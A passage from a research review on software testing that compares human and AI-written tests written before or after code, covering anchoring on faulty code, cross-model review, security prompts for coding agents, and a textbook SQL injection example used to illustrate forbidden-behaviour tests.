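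In the experiment, 106 people reviewed a change with five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One bug resembled the error in the refund function. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code checked for a level greater than 2, so customers at level 2 did not get it. The other bug was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the United Kingdom.

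| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

File position clearly affected whether participants found the discount bug. The result for the missing `break` was in the same direction but could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to show that position matters more for one kind of bug than for another. The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet more than 70% of participants thought position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

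A runnable test does not depend on the reader's attention in this way. A test that expects a 10% discount at level 2 will catch a wrong discount wherever the file appears in the list. The result also matters for the trial proposed in the previous section, because file order alone could explain a difference in the defects people find if those who write expectations first tend to open different files first. The researchers would need to control the order.

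### Writing tests before one's own code

Most experiments on test-first work measure whether it helps developers write better code. Santos and colleagues ran 12 of them, with 411 people at eight universities and four companies. They compared test-driven development with iterative test-last development, in which developers also divide the work into small pieces but write the tests for each piece after its code. The participants were new to both methods.

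Each person had two and a half hours per task. The two main tasks were to program a Mars rover and a bowling scorekeeper, like the programs that students tested in the previous section. The researchers then measured quality as the percentage of their own tests, which participants had not seen, that the code passed.

Across all 12 experiments, quality was about 7 percentage points lower with test-driven development than with test-last development. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the difference was not quite statistically significant. Test-last development did significantly better in three of the experiments, by 13 to 29 points, and test-driven development did so in none. Results varied a lot between experiments, and Santos and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance.

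In seven of the experiments, all participants worked test-last first and then used test-driven development. They might have become more skilled or more tired by then, but comparisons with the other experiments gave no sign that this distorted the results. Scores fell more for professionals than for students when they used test-driven development. Santos and colleagues suggest that professionals may be more resistant to a new method or less motivated in a training course.

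Earlier studies were often more favourable. Santos and colleagues list 36, with results from 39% worse to 267% better. Most compared test-driven development with the waterfall approach, in which developers finish the whole program before testing it. Developers who switch from waterfall to test-driven development start writing tests first and also work in much smaller steps, so either change could explain an improvement. Many of the favourable studies also followed teams for months or years, and the benefits of test-first work may take that long to appear.

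#### Small, steady steps

Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to separate the order of the work from the size of the steps. They recorded the programming of 39 professionals in training workshops at two companies, which gave 82 usable records of a person working on a task. Software in the code editor divided each record into cycles, each of which ended when the tests passed. The researchers then measured four things:

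- the median length of a cycle
- how much the lengths varied
- the percentage of cycles in which the developer wrote the test first
- the percentage spent on refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does.

Fucci and colleagues used regression to see which features of the development cycles predicted code quality, measured with the researchers' own tests. Shorter cycles went with better code. Cutting the median cycle from about 50 minutes, the longest in the data, to the average of 8 minutes corresponded to a quality gain of about 14 percentage points. More regular cycles also went with better code, though that result was not significant on its own. The share of test-first cycles added so little predictive value that the selection procedure dropped it from the model. The researchers conclude that test-driven development may help because it encourages small, steady steps,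 whether the tests or the code come first in each step.

This result is observational, and the final model explains only 12% of the variation in quality. The result also does not rule out a useful effect of writing tests first. In the fuller model, the standard error for the share of test-first cycles is 0.14 points of quality per percentage point. For a developer who did no refactoring, a rise of 30 percentage points in test-first cycles could therefore be associated with quality anywhere from about 8 points lower to 8 points higher. The model also does not account for which task a person was doing. Everyone was told to use test-driven development on the hardest task, so its difficulty could have hidden a benefit of writing tests first.

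But other evidence supports that explanation. Fucci and colleagues cite two controlled experiments by Pančur and Ciglarič, who kept step sizes similar in both groups and found no evidence that the order of testing and coding affected quality or productivity. Santos and colleagues also compared methods with short cycles and found no advantage for writing tests first.

#### Why these results do not settle the question for reviewers

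In these experiments, people wrote their own code. The researchers graded the finished program and did not measure how well people detect faults in code they receive. The closest counterpart with an AI assistant is the steering effect, because both concern whether having a test first changes the code written afterward.

A developer has some idea of the right behaviour before writing a function, so a test written five minutes later may still reflect that idea. A reviewer who receives a finished function may form the idea while reading it, when anchoring could do the most harm. Finding no benefit for developers who write tests before their own code is therefore weak evidence about reviewers.

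Fucci and colleagues gave participants fixed requirements at the start, which may have hidden another benefit of writing tests first. They note that when requirements are unclear or changing, the practice may help developers understand them and notice what is missing.

### Finding faults in someone else's program

An older experiment did measure fault detection in programs that the participants had not written. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version, 1987) compared three ways of looking for faults. The participants were 42 students, in groups of 29 and 13, and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The experiment used four programs containing 34 faults in total. Each participant examined three of the programs, using a different method for each.

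| Method | What people had at the start | How they looked for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | Specification and source code | Worked out what the code does and compared it with the specification |
| Functional testing | Specification and a program they could run | Chose inputs from the specification and compared the outputs with it |
| Structural testing | Source code, a description of the input format and a program they could run | Chose inputs to run every statement, then received the specification and compared the outputs with it |

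Among the professionals, code reading found the most faults, 16 percentage points more of a program's faults than the average of the two testing methods. Functional testing found 11 points more than structural testing, so code reading found about 10 points more than functional testing and 22 points more than structural testing. Code readers also found about 1.5 more faults per hour than people who used the other methods. In the larger student group, code reading and functional testing did about equally well, and structural testing did worse. The smaller student group showed no significant differences.

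#### Reading by stepwise abstraction

The code readers used a method called reading by stepwise abstraction. The reader starts with the smallest parts of the program, works out what each part does, and combines these findings into a description of the whole program. The reader compares this description with the specification only after completing it.

For the refund function, the reader would describe the first `if` statement as "full price when the day is below 30", the second as "otherwise, half the price, rounded down, through day 60", and the last line as "otherwise nothing". Together, these descriptions show that the code refunds the full price through day 29 and half the price from day 30 through day 60. The shop's rule gives the full price through day 30, so the code and the rule differ on that day.

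Writing expectations first keeps the code from influencing the reviewer's idea of correct behaviour, but that idea can still influence how they read the code. Stepwise abstraction guards against this by having them describe exactly what the code does. A reviewer who knows that day 30 earns a full refund may glance at `day < 30` and assume it includes day 30, but is more likely to notice the missing day if they have to describe the line exactly.

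Basili and Selby did not test whether this separation explains the readers' success. The readers had the specification from the start, so they could have looked at it while describing the code. The method also needs a specification that did not come from the code. In earlier experiments with other kinds of code reading, Hetzel found reading inferior to testing, and Myers found the two equally effective.

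#### Choosing inputs from the specification or the code

The two testing methods provide some evidence for the strength premise from the second section, that tests written without the code catch nearly as many defects. Functional testers, who never saw the source code, found at least as many faults as structural testers in every group, allowing for chance. The comparison somewhat favours the functional testers because structural testers chose their inputs without the specification, whereas a developer who reads generated code before writing tests normally also knows what was requested.

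Structural testers were especially poor at finding omissions, such as a missing check for duplicate records. In 44% of cases, a structural tester found none of the omission faults in a program. Structural testers choose inputs to run every statement in the code, which doesn't prompt them to test for missing statements. On average, testers' inputs ran 97% of a program's statements, and running more statements was not correlated with finding more faults.

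Both groups of testers judged outputs against the specification, so the comparison is between sources of test inputs. It does not measure what happens when people take the expected results from the code, as in the saved refund test from the first section.

Testers also reported only 70% of the faults visible in the output of their own tests. Writing down the expected output in advance and letting a computer compare it with the actual output would reduce the number of missed faults, even for someone who has already read the code.

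Functional testers had little sense of how many faults they had missed. When the professionals estimated what percentage of the faults they had found, code readers' estimates correlated strongly with the true percentage (0.79), but functional testers' estimates showed no correlation. The professionals had also expected functional testing to be the most effective method. A developer whose tests all pass could be similarly overconfident.

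### What carries over to AI-generated code

The findings about human attention probably carry over best to AI-generated code, because the reviewer is still a person. Reviewers are likely to miss more in the last files of a change, whoever wrote it, and to overlook wrong outputs that no test flags. The effect of file position could be larger when people review changes from coding agents, which can edit many files at once. Fregnan and colleagues used only five files and expected a stronger effect in longer reviews.

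Whether it helps to read the tests first depends on who wrote them. If a model wrote both the tests and the code, a reviewer who starts with the tests may adopt the model's misinterpretation of the request before seeing any code. But a team that relies on generated tests needs to check them, and reviewers in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues found more than twice the share of test bugs when they read the tests first. A reviewer could write a short list of expected results from the request, check the generated tests against it, and then open the code.

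The experiments on test-driven development provide little evidence on whether a reviewer should write down expectations before seeing the code. Their explanation based on small steps may not apply to reviewing AI-generated code, because it concerns people who write code in cycles of a few minutes. Asking an assistant for smaller pieces of code might make each piece easier to check, but these experiments did not test that. They also studied people, so their results do not show how coding agents respond to test-first instructions.

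Basili and Selby's participants had to find faults in unfamiliar programs, much like someone who receives generated code. Their result on omissions should also hold when a model leaves the code out. The ranking of the methods is less certain to hold. Code reading found more faults in how parts of a program fit together, while functional testing found more faults in conditions and branches, and a language model may produce a different mix of faults than the four programs contained. The testers also had detailed specifications, some with worked examples, for programs of at most 365 lines. A developer who gave an assistant a one-sentence request for a feature would first have to write the specification.

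## Experiments on models that write tests before or after the code

Tests written by an AI assistant are a separate check on its code only if the code has not shaped them. If a developer requests the refund function and then asks for tests in the same conversation, the model writes the tests with `day < 30` in its context and may copy the error, as happened with the saved test in the first section.

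Researchers can compare writing tests before and after the code with better control in models than in people, because a model has no memory of the code in a new conversation. The same model can write tests for the same faulty program with and without the code in the prompt.

### Tests from the description, the code or both

Konstantinou and colleagues made this comparison with five models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They took programming tasks from three Python benchmarks, HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that often need external libraries).

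To collect faulty programs, the researchers had each model write ten solutions per task and ran them on the benchmark's own tests. They kept solutions that ran but returned a wrong output and discarded those that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. If several faulty solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The faults in the experiment are therefore harder to expose than typical faults.

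The models then wrote tests in new conversations from the task description alone, from the description and the faulty code, or from the code alone. In another condition, meant to imitate ordinary use of an assistant, the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code. The researchers inserted the faulty program into that conversation as the model's own earlier answer, so that every condition used the same faults. Models could repair tests that did not compile, but they could not change a test in response to its failure.

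Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting techniques that let the model see the code. The model either reasoned step by step before writing the tests, checked its finished tests by answering questions about them, or summarised the code in words before writing the tests. The table gives the loss in fault detection, in percentage points, compared with the description alone.

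| Model | Description and code | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-checking | Summary first | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 20.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 12.7 |

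All of these losses are statistically significant. The averages here come from the individual models' figures. The paper gives averages of 13.4 for step-by-step reasoning and 11.7 for the same conversation, but the differences don't affect the conclusion.

Once a model had the code, the description hardly helped. The fault detection rate was only 1.9 points lower for tests written from the code alone than for tests written from the code and the description, and the difference was not significant for any model. A developer who pastes the requirements next to the code and asks for tests may therefore get tests that are little better at finding faults than tests written from the code alone.

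Asking a model for independence may not work either. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a human-written program that miscounted satellites by status. Researchers gave models the faulty code and asked for a second, independent way to compute the count. Some prompts also forbade shared code or supplied the satellite catalogue's own definitions. The second versions that worked still reproduced the defect, although they had new names and comments that cited the documentation. This was a single task, but the result is consistent with the failure of the prompting techniques.

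#### Triggering a fault and detecting it

To find out why the tests were worse, Konstantinou and colleagues distinguished between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it checks an output that differs between the faulty program and the correct one, whatever result the test expects. It detects the fault only if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. The comparison below covers four possible tests of the refund function with a price of 1001 cents.

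| Test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Triggers the fault | Detects the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, expects 1001 | passes | passes | no | no |
| Day 30, expects 1001 | fails | passes | yes | yes |
| Day 30, expects 500 | passes | fails | yes | no |
| Day 30, expects 900 | fails | fails | yes | no |

Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, but their inputs often triggered the fewest. So the models that saw the code were at least as good at choosing inputs that trigger faults, but they more often failed to give the right expected result.

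Neither code coverage nor the number of tests explains the difference in fault detection well. Depending on the model, tests from the description alone ran between 95.7% and 99.2% of the lines of code, and tests from the same conversation ran between 95.2% and 98.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-checking technique and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults.

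Wrong expected results are therefore the likely cause. However, Konstantinou and colleagues did not grade the expected results directly, and some of the tests may have been too loose rather than wrong. For example, a test that only requires the refund on day 30 to be positive would pass on both programs.

Their measures also do not distinguish an expected result of 500, which agrees with the faulty code, from one of 900, which is an unrelated mistake. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* makes this distinction by counting "misguided tests", which pass on the buggy version and fail on the fixed one. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 methods from real Java projects. When they saw the buggy version instead of the fixed one, they wrote significantly more misguided tests and fewer tests that found the bug.

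That study's remedy, a description written by the model, worked when it replaced the buggy code but made little difference when added alongside it. This may be why summarising the code first did not help in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, where the model still had the code.

#### Weaker task descriptions

Developers' task descriptions are rarely as careful as those in benchmarks, so Konstantinou and colleagues also tested three weakened versions of each MBPP description, which left out information, used vaguer words, or changed the syntax and formatting. Tests generated from these versions still detected more faults than tests generated from the full description and the code, by 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points respectively. For some models, a weakened description did better than the original.

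This result probably depends on the kind of task. MBPP consists of short, basic exercises, and a model can often infer what a vaguely worded exercise is supposed to do. But if a description leaves out the rule that a particular shop gives full refunds through day 30, and the program is faulty, the model can't get the correct expected result for a test from either one.

#### The faults that the tests missed

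Even the best condition missed about 75% of the faults. This is partly because the faults were chosen to be hard, so the figure does not apply to defects in general. But other studies suggest that models are weak both at choosing inputs and at working out expected results.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and Yang, 2026) examined 14,320 tests from four models and found that the tests seldom tried unusual values. Coverage was 35% for null arguments, 39% for empty ones and 24% for negative ones, compared with more than 93% for true-or-false arguments. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, models received inputs known to trigger the faults and a written description of the intended behaviour. Their test suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults, so better inputs alone would not be enough.

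A developer can therefore expect tests requested before the code to catch more bugs than tests requested afterwards, but still to miss many, so the tests do not replace reading the code.

### An earlier study with older models

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already measured how faulty code affects the tests a model writes. They gave five kinds of prompt to each of 11 models of that time, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3. The table averages their results over three benchmarks. A test is correct if it passes on the correct program, and only correct tests count towards the faults detected.

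| In the prompt | Correct tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47.1% | 38.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 35.5% |
| Incorrect code only | 47.0% | 23.3% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the contrast between correct and incorrect code, but a developer who does not yet know whether the code is correct can choose only whether to show it to the model. Adding incorrect code to the description made many more tests wrong but lowered fault detection by only 2.5 percentage points. Detection of the faults in the code shown to the model fell by 5.7 points, from 69.0% to 63.3%.

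These losses are much smaller than the 13.2 points that Konstantinou and colleagues found. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues chose faulty programs at random rather than picking hard ones. If a program is wrong on many inputs, a single correct test can expose it, even if the other tests copy its errors. When only one boundary case is wrong, as in the refund function, one copied error can hide the fault.

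In the study's best-known result, on real software, models detected 13.5% of bugs when shown the corrected code and 7.1% when shown the buggy code, with no task description in either case. These percentages come from 41 of the 993 tasks the researchers tried. For most of the others, the models wrote no correct tests with either version of the code.

The scoring was also strict, because a model got credit for a bug only if every test it had written for that task was correct. When each correct test counted on its own, the figures were 35.3% and 31.0%. Under the strict scoring, two of the 11 models, GPT-4-turbo and one version of Claude 3, account for about four fifths of the gap, and five models show no gap. The result agrees with the newer experiment but adds little evidence about the size of the effect.

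#### A model's own code and other code

Huang and colleagues also report that models were misled less by their own incorrect code than by incorrect code from elsewhere. They compared the share of correct tests that a model wrote when the prompt contained correct code with the share when it contained incorrect code. Incorrect code lowered the share by 17.1 points on average when it came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. This seems to contradict the worry about asking one model for both the code and the tests.

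The averages do not show the large differences between models. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4 lost 16.1 points with its own incorrect code but gained 6.6 with incorrect code from elsewhere, the opposite of the general pattern. A larger share of CodeLlama's tests were correct when it was given incorrect code than when it was given correct code, regardless of who wrote the code. Huang and colleagues compared the correctness of the tests but do not report how many faults the tests detected in each case.

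Even if the difference is real, it does not mean that a model evaluates its own code well. The comparison measures how much additional harm seeing incorrect code does. Suppose a model wrongly treats day 29 as the last day for a full refund. It will probably write a test that expects 500 cents on day 30 whether or not its own function is in the prompt. Faulty code from elsewhere could introduce a mistake that the model would not otherwise have made. If the tests and the code already share an error, showing the model its own code should cause only a small loss.

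### Errors that tests and code share

Some researchers have one model write the tests and the code in separate conversations, so that it can't see the code when it writes the tests. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, does this and finalizes the tests before generating the code. It notes that a misunderstanding of the specification can still appear in both the code and the tests' expected outputs.

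*Coding Triangle* (2025) indicates how large the remaining overlap can be. Models solved programming problems and then wrote their own tests for them. When a model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed up to 40 percentage points more often than on the real tests. When the model supplied random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5 points. The comparison is not exact because the two sets had different inputs, but it suggests that the expected outputs were a larger problem than the inputs. The models' own tests still exposed some errors.

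Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. The researchers ran each model's suites on correct code written by people and on wrong code that the model had written for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct human code | Suites that failed the model's wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
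| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

With Fable 5, 44% of the suites failed the correct human code, but only 13% failed the model's own wrong code. One would expect this if the model interpreted the specification the same way in its tests and its code, but differently from the human programmer. The evidence is thin, because Fable 5 produced wrong code in only seven repositories, and the 95% interval for the 13% runs from 1% to 29%. Some suites may also have failed the human code over details that the specification left open.

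The table also shows that most suites from three of the four models did not pass correct code. Fault detection does not capture this problem, because a suite counts as detecting a fault if one of its tests does, even if its other tests are wrong. With these suites, a failure would often have led the developer to look for a fault that was not there.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same two problems in a different task. Three models rewrote small programs that had stopped working properly after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. In each answer, the model wrote both a new program and up to five tests with expected outputs. The researchers judged the programs with hidden tests and ran each one on a typical input.

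| Model | Wrong programs that passed the typical input and the model's own tests | Correct programs that failed the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 of 43 (21%) | 61 of 94 (65%) |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 10 of 65 (15%) | 53 of 109 (49%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 15 of 23 (65%) | 23 of 176 (13%) |

GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, wrote the fewest wrong programs and raised the fewest false alarms, but its wrong programs usually passed its own tests. The other two models' tests caught more of their wrong programs, partly because they rejected so many programs, right or wrong. If this pattern holds for stronger models, their tests will raise fewer false alarms without becoming much better at exposing the remaining errors. This is still a guess, because GPT-5.6-luna wrote only 23 wrong programs.

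### Asking a different model

A second model might not share the first one's misreadings. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) leaves open whether separate conversations are enough or whether the tests should come from another model. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models often fail on the same problems, which is some reason to doubt that a second model's misreadings would differ.

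In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each drafted solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
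| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's results, but GPT-5.5 broke many of Claude's correct programs when it reviewed them, so using a different model does not by itself explain the improvement. Claude did slightly worse when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts than when solving the problems alone, so its success as a reviewer may only reflect its greater skill at solving them. GPT-5.5 achieved about 70% of the same improvement by reviewing its own drafts. The reviewers wrote no tests, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about whether another model's tests would be more independent.

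In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured more directly which errors different reviewers miss. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, had produced 30 items, and each contained five planted errors. A third of the items were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two new reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors between them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a significant improvement.

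However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from using a more capable reviewer. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed 36% of the errors, but both missed 43%, which is a correlation of about 0.31 by the formula for shared misses given earlier.

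Song's comparison may also favour the second model. A program matched each reviewer's findings to Korean descriptions of the planted errors, partly by keywords. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have scored them too low. On the code items alone, Claude's reviews of its own work scored higher than GPT-5.4's reviews when the score penalised false alarms.

In a different part of their study, Chen and colleagues tested whether another model's tests catch more of a model's wrong code than its own tests do. Four models repaired programs by choosing from a list of code fragments, and each also wrote test inputs. On the 21 tasks for which every model had produced usable inputs, a model's own tests missed 16.1% of its wrong repairs on average, and other models' tests missed 18.7%. Tests from GPT-5.6-luna, which was also the best at repairing programs, caught the most wrong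 repairs or tied for the most, whichever model had made the repairs.

This suggests choosing the most capable model to write the tests, even if it also wrote the code. But Chen and colleagues made the comparison only after seeing their main results, and it involved few wrong repairs. The models also chose only the inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the software, so the comparison did not examine the main concern about generated tests, which is that a model may put its own misreading into the expected outputs. This can happen with most new code, because there is no old program to supply the right answers.

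### Developers who use generated tests

None of these studies measured how people write tests or review code, so they do not show that a person who reads faulty code will write worse tests, or that the loss would be close to 11 points. A new conversation removes the faulty code from the model's context completely, whereas a person who has read the code will remember some of it. On the other hand, a person may know things that are in neither the description nor the code. For example, a developer who has dealt with the shop's customers may remember that they get a full refund on day 30 and reject an expected result of 500 cents.

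The studies also don't show how well developers check generated tests. In the TiCoder study, everyone rejected the two wrong expected outputs they saw, but one was obviously wrong. Tests written after faulty code are harder to check, because their expected results match a program that the developer may already find convincing. None of the studies compared the faults that people miss with those that models miss. If a developer and a model tend to misread the same sentence of a request, the developer may approve the model's wrong tests even when the model wrote them before the code.

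## Experiments on models given requirements or tests in advance

Experiments on the steering effect measure how much a model's code improves when the model receives tests or requirements in advance. The results depend on which tests are used for grading, because a program can pass the tests the model received and still fail others.

### Tests in the request

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation*, gave GPT-4 Turbo problems from MBPP, HumanEval and the programming contest site CodeChef. The model first worked from the description alone. If its program failed the public tests, it tried again with those tests in the prompt. If that failed too, it received the error reports and made up to five attempts to correct the code. The table gives the share of problems solved by the end of each stage, as measured by private tests withheld from the model.

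| Stage | MBPP | HumanEval | CodeChef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 70% | 79% | 23% |
| Second attempt, with tests | 82% | 88% | 26% |
| Corrections after failed tests | 88% | 93% | 30% |

The gains persist on unseen tests, so the model was not just fitting its code to the examples. The gain on MBPP is about as large as the gain from adding tests to the prompt in the TiCoder simulation. In some cases the logic was already right, and the model needed the tests only for the expected function name and input format. Meta's Llama 3, which started from a lower score, gained 30 points on MBPP from the second attempt, compared with 13 for GPT-4.

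This design could reveal gains but not losses, because the model never retried a problem it had already solved. In a separate run that varied the number of tests, Mathews and Nagappan found that adding tests sometimes turned a correct solution into a wrong one.

#### Agents working on real projects

Most newer experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code and produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark grades the patch with tests that the project's developers wrote for the real fix. Normally the agent does not see these tests.

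*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) showed the tests to its agents. The system used GPT-5 to propose patches, debug each failing test and try again. It solved 94.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, compared with 68.0% when a model had to write the tests.

The 26-point gap overstates what the tests contributed. With the developers' tests, the system was graded on the same tests it had been working to pass. With its own tests, it could not change a test after writing it, so a wrong test misled it for the rest of the task. Han and colleagues give this as the main reason their system did worse than others in that condition. The comparison is therefore between good tests and partly wrong ones, and does not show how the agents would have done without tests. On tasks where all the model's own tests were valid, the system solved 93.3%, although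 those tasks may have been easier.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. They took patches that an older system had written for 449 issues without the developers' tests, then had a model revise them using those tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of resolved issues rose from 229 to 243, about 3 percentage points. Among the patches that passed the revealed tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something that had worked before. The models were older than GPT-5 and received the tests only after a first patch existed, so the two experiments do not establish how much a current agent gains.

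#### Telling an agent to work test-first

Developers can also tell an agent to write its own tests before the code, instead of supplying tests themselves. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tried this on 100 SWE-bench Verified issues with a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. In a third condition, the agent also received a list of the existing tests that covered each file.

| Measure | Plain request | Told to work test-first | Test-first, with list of tests |
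|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Issues with a patch | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| Existing tests broken | 6.1% | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30% | 33% | 33% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that test-first instructions are counterproductive unless the agent knows which tests to check, but the evidence of harm is weak. With the test-first instruction alone, four patches caused 683 of the 799 test failures, and for two of those four issues the agent with the plain request had produced no patch. The share of patches that broke something hardly differed between conditions. The instruction did not help this model resolve more issues, however.

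### Security requirements in the request

A request can also include security requirements. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote specifications for 100 web applications, from a page that greets the user to platforms with several kinds of accounts. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once from the specification plus a fixed paragraph of security requirements. These included protecting database queries, hashing passwords and letting users change only their own data. Andročec then ran the same automated security scanners on all 400 applications.

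| Measure | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Serious findings in the agents' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| Serious warnings about outside packages, total | 198 | 344 |
| Outside packages per application | about 3 | about 6 |

After adjustment for tool, language and application complexity, the paragraph reduced the number of findings by 35% (confidence interval 29% to 40%). The reduction was similar for both agents. It appeared smaller for complex applications, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

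Warnings about packages increased because the agents installed more of them. The number of serious warnings per installed package did not rise. To meet the requirements, the agents installed libraries for tasks such as hashing passwords and storing sessions, and some of these depended on other packages with known vulnerabilities. The application often did not need the libraries, perhaps because the agents treated "hash passwords" as a request for a password system. In 38 pairs of applications whose specification mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the applications built with the security paragraph in the prompt included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it.

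The experiment cannot show that the security wording itself caused the improvement, because the second prompt was also longer and led the agents to build more. Andročec suggests comparing the security wording with a paragraph of the same length on another subject.

#### What the scanners could not see

The scanners counted suspicious patterns, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of them. Much of the improvement was in problems that a scanner can detect from outside, such as missing security headers and unsafe cookie settings. Coverage varied by language. The scanners did not check the third-party packages in PHP applications, and the PHP code analyser reported only four problems in 60 applications.

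Some security rules depend on what the application is for, such as a rule that customers may view only their own orders. A scanner may detect that a page lacks a standard protection, but it has no information about such rules. Andročec also checked whether the applications started, which 386 did, but did not measure whether they met their functional requirements.

A reminder about security may help less in existing projects. An agent that builds a new application chooses its default settings, but in an existing project someone has already chosen most of them. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real projects, on which only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure and hints about the vulnerability did not help. On BaxBench, another benchmark Andročec describes, a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others.

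A newer model still produces working code far more often than secure code. Results from the security company Endor Labs, published in June 2026, show that Claude Fable 5 produced a working solution for 59.8% of 200 real coding tasks and a secure one for 19.0% (Compagna, 2026). At least two in five tasks therefore ended with code that worked but was not secure, which was also common in the experiments with human programmers.

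### Tests of forbidden behaviour

Ordinary tests check that a program does what a cooperative user wants, so they can all pass on code with a serious vulnerability. Suppose a shop needs a function that finds a customer's orders by email address, and the assistant writes this:

```python
def orders_for(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
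```

The database contains order 1 from `ann@example.com` and order 2 from `bob@example.com`.

| Text entered as the email | Expected result | Code returns | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ann@example.com` | Order 1 | Order 1 | passes |
| `cy@example.com` | Nothing | Nothing | passes |
| `' OR '1'='1` | Nothing | Orders 1 and 2 | fails |

The first two tests are ordinary functional tests. The third is a forbidden-behaviour test, which checks that something does not happen. Here it checks that text that is nobody's email address never returns an order. The quotation mark at the start of the text ends the email early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The command then selects every order where the email is empty or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every order. The usual fix is to pass the email to the database separately from the command, so that the database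 treats it only as data.

A developer who doesn't know about SQL injection might still have found the same fault by testing an ordinary boundary case, such as the address `o'brien@example.com`. The address is valid, but its apostrophe also ends the text early and makes the query fail with an error.

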